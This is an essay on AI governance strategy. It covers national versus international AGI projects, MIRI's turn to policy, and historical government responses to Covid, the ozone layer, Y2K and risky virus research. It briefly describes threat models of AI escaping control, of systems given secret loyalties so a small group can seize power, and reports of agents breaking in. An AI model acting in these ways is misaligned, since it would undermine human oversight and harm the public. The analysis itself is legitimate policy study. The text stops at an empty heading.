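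Schneier and Sanders's plan would set pay at civil service levels, and they accept that many of the best engineers would probably leave for private laboratories if any survived. Losing them would matter less for a public utility than for a project meant to stay ahead of China. Several readers of Schneier's blog were more worried about who would be in charge. One predicted that the current administration would use the companies for authoritarian control. The question hasn't arisen so far, since investors have kept both companies in business and Anthropic listed on the stock market in November.

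In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on 2 November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize AI companies without waiting for a crash and without rescuing their owners. He describes AI as a dangerous business that is embedding itself in the security state. But confiscation would hand that business to the same government the security agencies belong to, so the outcome would depend heavily on which part of the state took charge.

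### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. "Western" here mostly means American. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

One project would end the race between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could ease the race without a merger. A merger would also end some benefits of competition, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and sometimes publish safety research to appear more responsible.

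The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A pause would also be hard to justify in a project that politicians had created to beat China, however large its lead.

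If several companies are developing AI, a thief needs to break into only one of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. Aschenbrenner thinks only a government project could be secure enough. Hadshar and Davidson, who say they aren't security experts, don't see why the government couldn't protect several companies or force them to protect themselves.

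They worry most that a single project might let a small group seize permanent control, perhaps by giving the AI systems secret loyalties. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, because it would not have to sell them to keep up with competitors. And it would be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be, partly because the president would not have to divide attention among them. Congress could write safeguards into the project's rules, but a government could repeal those rules more easily than it could recreate a competitor.

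Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because of this concentration of power, but they say it is very unclear. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either approach matters more than the number of projects. They describe two compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share models almost as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep developing their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

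Supporters of a single project can reply with some simple arithmetic. Suppose each independent project has a 5 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, and that one such AI would be enough for a catastrophe. With five projects, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23 percent

The figures are invented, and the combined risk would be lower if all five companies used similar methods and so tended to succeed or fail together. Five careful companies would also be safer than a single project if haste or bad management raised that project's risk above 23 percent.

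### When a competent state is more dangerous

Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power implies that a more competent state might not do better with AI, though they don't put it that way and most arguments about government and AI assume the opposite. A very well run government project could build superintelligence, keep it secret and use it to rule without anyone's consent, while a badly run one might waste money and fall behind, leaving private competitors to limit its power.

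A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a project succeeds with probability *c*, which stands for the government's competence. If it succeeds, its leaders abuse the result with probability *q*. Good use is worth 1, abuse costs *H* and a failed project costs *L*. The expected value is:

*c* × [(1 − *q*) − *qH*] − (1 − *c*) × *L*

More competence makes things worse when a successful project is, on average, worse than a failed one. That is true whenever:

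*q* > (1 + *L*) / (1 + *H*)

If a government AI project is worth +1 when it succeeds and is not abused, −9 when it succeeds and is abused, and −1 when it fails, then greater competence lowers the expected value once the chance that a successful project is abused exceeds 20 percent. At 30 percent, a government with a 0.9 chance of success has an expected value of −1.9, compared with −1.3 for one with a 0.3 chance, so the less competent government is safer.

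The result depends on how bad failure would be. Falling behind schedule is a mild failure, but losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone. If failure is at least as bad as abuse, the threshold reaches 100 percent and extra competence never hurts. This helps explain why people disagree. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field, so they focus more on tyranny. Someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably kill everyone has much more reason to want a competent government.

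The effect of state competence can also depend on which parts of the state are competent. Better engineers and spies make a government-run AI project more likely to succeed, while better courts and a more alert Congress make it less likely to be abused. If only the engineers and spies improved, the government would be more capable, but the country could become more dangerous.

### Sharing control with other countries

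Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes a design meant to keep the advantages of a single project without letting one country control superintelligence. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, an international organization for satellite communications. Its founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to do the project's work.

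The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing the weights, or changing the values that developers try to give the AI, would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. But the other members couldn't pass anything the United States opposed, because together they would have only 48 percent.

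Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the project. Half the data centres would therefore be abroad, every founder's leaders could use a kill switch, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Unlocking the weights would again take two-thirds of the founders. But the weights have to be usable while the AI is running, and half the data centres would be in the United States. The plan therefore needs hardware that a determined host government couldn't tamper with, and the proposal includes the condition "if technically feasible".

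Forethought's proposed international project would require more competence than a national project but less trust in any one government. Involving more countries would add bureaucracy and make secrets more likely to leak. Forethought accepts that clumsy decisions could let competitors catch up, or even lead to an AI takeover. It only tentatively prefers an international project, and considers well-regulated private companies one of the serious alternatives. Kokotajlo's United Nations project would have a better claim to represent the world, but Forethought considers it less feasible and worries about deadlock in the Security Council.

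### Would centralizing slow AI down?

Many critics of state projects expect them to be slow. They argue that merging the AI companies would remove competition and leave fewer people to try unusual ideas, and that officials would add paperwork. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) responds to a proposal that the US government build its own AI industry, from chips to applications. Lockwood complained that policy reports on AI often describe the world as it was six months earlier, which is a very long time in AI, even if it is short for a government.

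For people who share Grace's wish to slow AI down, a government project's sluggishness may be an advantage, because a single slow project might take years longer to reach superintelligence than several competing companies. Some of them therefore want a government project for the same reason that free-market critics oppose it. They have to hope that it will be slow to make AI more capable but quick to notice danger, which is an odd combination to expect from one bureaucracy. They also need it to be the only project, or a faster one elsewhere will overtake it.

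A well-funded project might not be slow. Aschenbrenner wants trillions of dollars spent on chips and power so that the United States can win the AI race. Forethought's proposed international project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner by the proposal's own account. The proposal's rationale is that the project would gain a large lead and be able to stop and start development. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the governments in charge would actually stop when an extremely valuable technology was almost finished and a rival was somewhere behind them.

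## Whether changes of strategy followed changes of belief about governments

Most people in this debate hold an opinion of governments that suits their strategy, but they may have chosen the strategy first. Working at an AI company gives someone a motive to think that regulators are hopeless, as years of drafting rules can give someone a motive to think that rules work. People who changed strategy are the best test, because if beliefs about governments drove their choices, those beliefs should have changed first.

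### MIRI's turn to governments

MIRI made the biggest change in strategy. It spent most of its history on research, but since 2023 it has called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI had changed direction before, as its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its original aim in 2000 was to build such AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making AI safe. It later spent several years building a community of people worried about such risks, and then tried two kinds of technical research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the second had "largely failed". Governments play no part in Bourgon's account of these earlier changes.

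MIRI's leaders did think poorly of governments, though. In a September 2021 online chat that MIRI later published, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky whether public fear of AI could help by making every project harder. He replied that people might decide AI had to be a government project, and that the government would be "much more hopeless" than DeepMind.

Yudkowsky's main objection, though, was technical. Asked whether his gloom was about technical problems or coordination, he answered "Technical difficulties". He thought a slowdown might buy three months or two years, and asked what the delay was for if everybody died at the end of it. The participant pointed out that failing to stop AI worldwide sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky said he hadn't considered a world that well coordinated, because Earth was never going to manage it. So his strategy did rest partly on a belief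 about governments, but he was so sure of it that he no longer counted it among his reasons.

The order of events over the next two years matters most.

| When | What MIRI or its leaders did | What they thought of governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Still looking for a promising plan | Soares argued that even a warning shot probably wouldn't change much |
| Late December 2022 | Had joined public calls to stop building AGI | Little new optimism |
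| March 2023 | Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in TIME magazine | He had thought governments very unlikely to agree |
| Rest of 2023 | Made policy and communications the top priorities | More hopeful that governments might act |

MIRI publicly called for a stop before most of its optimism about policy developed in 2023. In a comment on MIRI's (2023) announcement of its new leadership, a staff member recalled that the organization had first joined the calls "on general principle, for lack of any better ideas".

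Yudkowsky's explanation of his TIME article is similar. The day after it appeared, he said friends had kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to stopping AI, and he decided it would be foolish not to try. Nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem, so he was relying on second-hand reports about ordinary people.

More direct evidence came later that year, when Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI leads to a doomsday scenario. At the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted so much interest. Its staff concluded that they had underestimated the public because they were used to people in tech dismissing their arguments.

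According to Bourgon, MIRI changed its strategy because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in public communication and what it might lead governments to do. MIRI had therefore come to see governments as more willing to act, but Bourgon says little about their competence and calls the difficulties of enforcing a worldwide halt obvious. Policy work still seemed "very unlikely to save us", and MIRI chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the organization as more hopeful about international agreements, "relatively speaking".

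It is hard to tell which change mattered more, as some invented figures show. Suppose MIRI had given technical research a 5 percent chance of success and a treaty 1 percent, and then raised the treaty to 2 percent. If its estimate for research fell to 0.5 percent, the treaty would have seemed more likely to succeed even without the new optimism. If research fell only to 1.5 percent, the treaty would have moved ahead only with both changes. Bourgon gives no such numbers. The events of December 2022 suggest that despair about research was enough to change what MIRI said in public, but MIRI made policy its top priority only after the encouraging signs of 2023.

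MIRI's remaining doubts about governments' competence may have shaped what it asked for. Bourgon notes that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume AI development. Soares suggested, among other things, working on enhancing human intelligence instead, partly because officials could judge success more easily. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Officials could use it without knowing how to certify that a model was safe, but they would still have to recognize an emergency.

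Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, wrote in a footnote to Bourgon's update that she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She had access to much the same information as her colleagues, so her lower expectations of governments probably contributed somewhat to her disagreement. But she also thought that MIRI was best at research. Another staff member wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

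### Aschenbrenner and Habryka

Aschenbrenner also changed his mind without becoming much more impressed by the state. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that he stopped trusting the private sector with AGI after joining an AI company, but remained "under no illusions about the government".

He does think the government can move suddenly. In early 2020, he was so sure the United States was ignoring Covid that he bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. Soares drew a much gloomier lesson from the pandemic, because governments didn't ban gain-of-function research. Both could be right, since a government that can spend heavily in a panic may still be unable to ban a field of science.

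The only evidence for Aschenbrenner's story is his own account, in an essay written to persuade. His case is stronger if readers see him as a believer in markets whom experience forced to change his mind. He also wasn't new to the subject, since Fortune (2025) reports that his essays and papers were circulating in AI safety circles before he joined OpenAI.

About a year after Grace's 2022 essay came out, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he and many others had changed strategy around the time of its release, and that slowing AI down had become a much more common goal. His best guess was that the essay had been very influential, though he found this hard to judge.

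He didn't mention any improvement in his opinion of governments. He had hesitated over Grace's proposal when he read a draft, and he still had doubts. Technological progress had done so much for humanity that he wanted an unusually strong case for stopping any of it, and he disliked arguments about jobs or copyright that would also condemn many harmless technologies.

The MIRI staff member remembered the shift differently. In that account, Grace's essay probably didn't change MIRI's position, except as one more sign that a pause might be politically possible. A more important figure was Kerry Vaughan, who started arguing publicly against building AGI between April and June 2022. If that is right, the change began at least five months before ChatGPT came out at the end of November.

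### Other explanations

ChatGPT created a political opportunity that explains much of what happened in 2023. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians at the time knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before founding UK AISI and hosting the first AI safety summit.

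Political opportunity and belief are hard to separate, because an opening attracts people partly by convincing them that governments will listen. We can tell them apart only when someone takes the opportunity while expecting little from it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky did in March 2023. Leicht thinks the opening had largely closed by 2025, because politicians believed they understood AI by then and many associated safety with the Biden administration. He advised advocates to change their agenda and save their political capital, which is still a strategy for influencing governments.

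Beliefs about particular institutions, such as whether Congress was willing to act, may have had a clearer effect on strategy. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter recalled a common belief that Congress wouldn't do anything significant soon, which made executive action appealing to people who thought time was running out. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, replied that advocates had been wrong to go around Congress, because an executive order becomes associated with one party.

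Expecting AGI sooner probably made people reconsider their strategies. GPT-4 impressed some at MIRI more than they had expected, and in a poll that autumn most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. That left little time for slow technical research, but also little time to negotiate a treaty, and people who expected AGI soon disagreed about what governments should do. Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027 and wanted the government to build it, while MIRI wanted governments to stop it.

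The founders' backgrounds help explain why the movement took so long to try politics. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes the people who started effective altruism and rationalism as largely academics and tech workers, whose culture rewarded original research more than organizing people. But backgrounds stay the same, so they can't easily explain a sudden change such as MIRI's. Yudkowsky and Soares still had a large say in its strategy after 2023, although Bourgon had taken over as chief executive. Backgrounds may also have affected strategy by shaping beliefs. People who spent their time with sceptical technologists concluded that the public wouldn't listen either.

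MIRI had enough money to change strategy, but there is little sign that funding determined which strategy it chose. Large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had left it with about $20 million in October 2023, and at the end of 2024 it still had enough for about two years (MIRI 2024). Its tax status limited how much it could spend on influencing policy directly, which may be one reason it put so much effort into public communication.

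Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that there were three researchers for every advocate working on US AI governance, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. He ran an advocacy group, so he had an interest in saying so. He tried to answer objections that nobody knew which policies would help, that the movement hadn't learned to advocate successfully, and that it lacked senior politicians. None of these objections is about government incompetence.

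Uncertainty about policy also affected funders. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, saw no consensus in 2021 even on whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. A funder that doesn't know what to ask governments for will tend to fund research, however competent it thinks governments are.

Access to AI companies gave people another reason to avoid public campaigns. Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that spreading fear would lose "a tremendous amount of goodwill".

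Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, offers some of the most direct support for the idea that beliefs came before strategy. He thinks the AI safety community seeks influence for itself partly because many members think the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. He knew the people he was describing well but didn't test the claim systematically.

Commercial interest is a more plausible explanation for Aschenbrenner's position than for MIRI's. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that he was an AI investor and "not a disinterested party", and his hedge fund later grew to $1.5 billion. Trillions in government spending on chips and power would probably benefit such a fund. But someone who sincerely expected AI to transform the world would also have invested in it, so the investments don't show that his argument was insincere.

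### What surveys and fieldwork add

Surveys could show whether these cases are typical, but the main ones covered other questions. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people with knowledge of the field in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked them for their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could safely get through the arrival of advanced AI, and how they would feel about funding 53 narrower goals. One of the people behind the survey later warned that it might have some odd omissions because it came just before ChatGPT. It is a useful record of what specialists wanted at that time, but it doesn't show whether they had changed their minds or why.

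The organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts in 2023, and 19 responded. The questions were mostly about recruitment, infrastructure and the field's relationship with effective altruism. GovAI's survey that spring was about what companies should do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) did measure trust in institutions, and found that the 524 machine learning researchers surveyed had high trust in international organizations. Most of them weren't part of the AI safety community, though, and trusting an international body is different from trusting one's own government.

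Fieldwork suggests that beliefs and strategies may also be correlated because people learn both from the same sources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the community develops and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer could easily pick up a low opinion of governments and a plan to join an AI company from the same forum at about the same time. The two would then be correlated across the field even if neither had caused the other.

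The evidence that changes of belief led to changes of strategy is therefore strongest for MIRI, and for beliefs about governments' willingness to act. MIRI's documents from 2021 to 2024 show that it became more hopeful about this willingness before it made policy its top priority. Neither those documents nor Aschenbrenner's essay shows a growing belief in governments' competence. For the rest of the field, the evidence is mostly what Habryka, Ngo and a few others remember or have noticed about the people around them. A better test would be to ask the same people every year how well they expect governments to perform and what they are working on, and see which answer changes first.

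## Whether governments notice and respond to a new danger in time

MIRI had looked for evidence about governments long before it changed its strategy. In 2013, it asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarizes the first findings. Sinick and MIRI listed six features of AGI, and thought a past case would be more informative if it shared most of them:

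- The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world may have very little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require solving a hard problem of global coordination.
- Preparing properly may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

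The first four features make a problem hard, and the fifth gives officials a reason to try to solve it. Sinick set climate change aside mainly because it lacks the fifth. Its worst effects will fall on poor people in poor countries rather than on policymakers, and he thought its expected damage was far smaller than what AGI might do. He also found the eradication of smallpox in 1979 only somewhat similar. The disease was thousands of years old, several countries had already eliminated it at home, and rich countries would save money if it disappeared. In 1968, the United States was spending about $100 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination.

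The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match to AI risk. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet those people failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick thought some of the reasons for this failure could apply to AI too. Senior officials had dismissed the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. He called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well.

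This modest conclusion came from a shallow investigation that relied on a single book about the crisis and covered only the failure to prevent it. After Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, Congress took less than three weeks to approve up to $700 billion to rescue the banks.

### Covid

The response to Covid was similar in this respect. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency a month later. The United States then wasted much of February, partly because the government's first test kits were faulty. Waiting is costly when a danger grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks will face about 25 times as many:

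2^(14/3) = 25.4

The eventual response was enormous. On 27 March, Congress approved about $2.2 trillion, a little over 10 percent of annual GDP. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. Governments helped by paying for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed. Even so, the WHO estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

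Soares and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from different parts of this record, Soares from the lack of a ban on virus research and Aschenbrenner from the sudden spending. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner finds the same delay followed by sudden action in the history of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale project didn't start until December 1941.

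Soares left out the spending and the vaccines, which show that governments could do hard things quickly once people were dying. Aschenbrenner did not mention that spending money is much easier than stopping something. Congress can approve $2 trillion without understanding virology, and almost everyone who receives the money will welcome it. A late response still helped against Covid because most people had not yet caught it, but it might be useless against an AI system that had already escaped control.

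Urgency about pandemic preparedness faded quickly. A commenter on the post by Soares (So8res) wrote that $30 billion for preparedness had been dropped from President Biden's main spending bill. Another pointed out that sums in the low billions had survived or were still under discussion.

Both also drew their lessons mainly from the United States. Taiwan started checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first announcement, and it recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020, compared with about 350,000 in the United States. Being an island helped, as did its experience in 2003 with SARS, a related disease. Taiwan's response is an encouraging sign that governments can learn from an earlier danger, but no country has had a comparable earlier experience with advanced AI.

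### Risky virus research

In 2022, a commenter asked Soares whether he would become more hopeful about warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The United States restricted it, but only after almost four years.

American officials were worried about gain-of-function research well before Covid. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The Obama administration paused funding for some of this work in 2014, and the first Trump administration let it resume in 2017, with a panel to vet the riskiest experiments. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved nearly all of them, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

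The Biden administration announced tighter rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Universities prepared to follow the rules from 6 May 2025. But on 5 May, Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains.

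Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. In July 2025 it suspended 40 existing projects, but hardly any of them involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of the research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by failing to report the dangerous projects they managed. If he is right, the president was willing to act but failed because the officials who had to carry out the order disagreed with it.

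The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, but took 449 days and came out on 28 July 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts before it let him go, saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. The policy bans federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread, if this could seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition.

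The policy still falls well short of the global ban Soares had in mind. It only encourages other countries to stop, and it doesn't prohibit privately funded work, because that would require a new law. Researchers and their institutions will still be the first to judge whether their own projects count as dangerous. A new federal board may audit up to a quarter of the projects they judge not to be, which is an improvement on trusting the programme staff.

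Implementation of the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research was due to start in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 stay suspended until the new system is ready (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

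Soares's statement that people had achieved "approximately nothing" was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. One of his commenters said that political activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform. The funding ban came slightly sooner than that, about five and a half years after Soares first urged people to work on the problem. But people who expect AGI within a few years can't wait that long.

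The officials who finally acted, NIH head Jay Bhattacharya and health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have both said that gain-of-function research created the Covid virus. Most officials before them had not taken the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. An AI disaster could be just as ambiguous, with some officials blaming the AI and others blaming hackers or a foreign government.

### The ozone layer

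MIRI looked only briefly at the ozone layer, but noted that it might be a case of policy-makers solving a global problem surprisingly fast. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They soon agreed to a complete phase-out instead, which rich countries finished by 1996. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

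Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol on the basis of scientific predictions, before the worst harm from ozone loss had happened. That is much closer to what AI safety advocates want than anything governments did about Covid. But the United States had unusually strong reasons to act. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States didn't need to trust anyone else to cut its own production. If one country stopped developing AI while its rivals carried on, it would lose most of the benefit of stopping.

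The industry's position changed too. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, expecting to sell substitutes.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, but it got little attention until the 1990s. The computer consultant Peter de Jager publicized it in his 1993 article *Doomsday 2000*, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American response in February 1998. Congress then made it legally safer for companies to share information about the problem. By December 1999, federal agencies reported that 99.9 percent of their most important systems were ready. The United States spent about $100 billion, most of it private money, and estimates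 of worldwide spending ran from $300 billion to $600 billion.

Very little went wrong. The American military lost access to information from some spy satellites for several hours. In the English city of Sheffield, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

Experts still disagree about whether the Y2K effort was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little had few serious problems. Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem as a consultant, replied in the Guardian in 2019 that programmers had found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. Both could be right, since banks and power companies may have needed the repairs while many other organizations could have waited and fixed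 whatever broke. Countries that started late also relied less on computers and could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

A successful effort to prevent an AI catastrophe would lead to the same dispute, since nobody could see the disaster it had prevented. But the year 2000 problem was much easier in other ways. Everyone knew the exact deadline, and each organization had a selfish reason to fix its own computers. The problem therefore lacks the first of MIRI's six features and mostly lacks the third.

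Governments took very different lengths of time to act in these four cases.

| Danger | Prominent warning | Strong government action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | Wuhan announcement, December 2019 | US emergency spending, March 2020 | 3 months |
| Year 2000 problem | De Jager's article, 1993 | US council, 1998 | About 5 years |
| Ozone layer | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
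| Risky virus research | Bird flu experiments, 2011 | US funding ban, 2026 | 15 years |

The start and end dates are debatable, especially for virus research, where the 2014 pause came after only three years. But governments were clearly fastest when people were already dying, and slowest when the danger was a possible accident that experts disagreed about.

### Banning what people want

A commenter on the So8res post attributed to Anders Sandberg the finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. The commenter's examples were chemical weapons, human cloning and CFCs, which had equally effective substitutes. The finding fits the ozone case well, but this is one person's memory of someone else's research, so it is weak evidence. Virus research also fits it poorly. Soares thought only a handful of researchers wanted to do that work, and a ban still took years. Evidently,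 being unpopular isn't enough if the few people who want something also advise the agency that funds it.

If the finding is right, it is bad news for anyone who wants to ban advanced AI, because more than a billion people use AI, and investors and armies want it to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, in a passage that one of Soares's defenders quoted. He said that bombs don't produce more and more gold as you make them more powerful, up to some unknown point where they ignite the atmosphere. He said he would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if making it more powerful didn't create more wealth.

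Companies wanted CFCs badly in 1974 but much less by 1987, because chemists were developing other refrigerants. This suggests that governments might find it easier to ban a particular kind of AI, such as systems that improve themselves without supervision, if safer systems could do most of the same useful work. Someone would first have to build those safer systems and show that they weren't much worse.

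### Official attention to AI since 2023

AI fits MIRI's list less well now than it did in 2013. Governments have had several years of experience with powerful models and some alarming incidents to learn from, but their attention has been intermittent.

Government attention to AI risk rose sharply after ChatGPT. Early in 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Safety Institute. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit that warned of possible catastrophic harm from AI. Governments continued to discuss the subject in 2024 at later summits and through a new network of safety institutes.

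By February 2025, when the summit series reached Paris, the mood had changed. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's statement. That summer, the G7, a group of rich democracies, published a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety", according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

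Governments retreated from regulating AI partly because Trump returned to office. His administration saw regulation as a threat to American companies and associated AI safety with left-wing causes. But Kraus shows that the retreat had begun earlier in Europe. France had proposed adding general-purpose models to the EU's AI law, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for them. In between, the French AI company Mistral, whose co-founders included a former French digital minister, had raised €105 million. France now had a company to protect, though it was no less able to regulate AI than before.

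Attention returned in 2026, with Mythos, the June executive order on model reviews and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Trump kept changing his tone. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force. By early November, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation, Bloomberg reported.

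By then, voters had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It would still need Trump's signature. Voters did side against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), though their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

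China's leaders may be paying attention too. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

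The essay and the appeal suggest that by late 2026, senior people in several governments had at least heard the argument that AI could escape human control, though neither commits anyone to anything.

### How the forecasts have done

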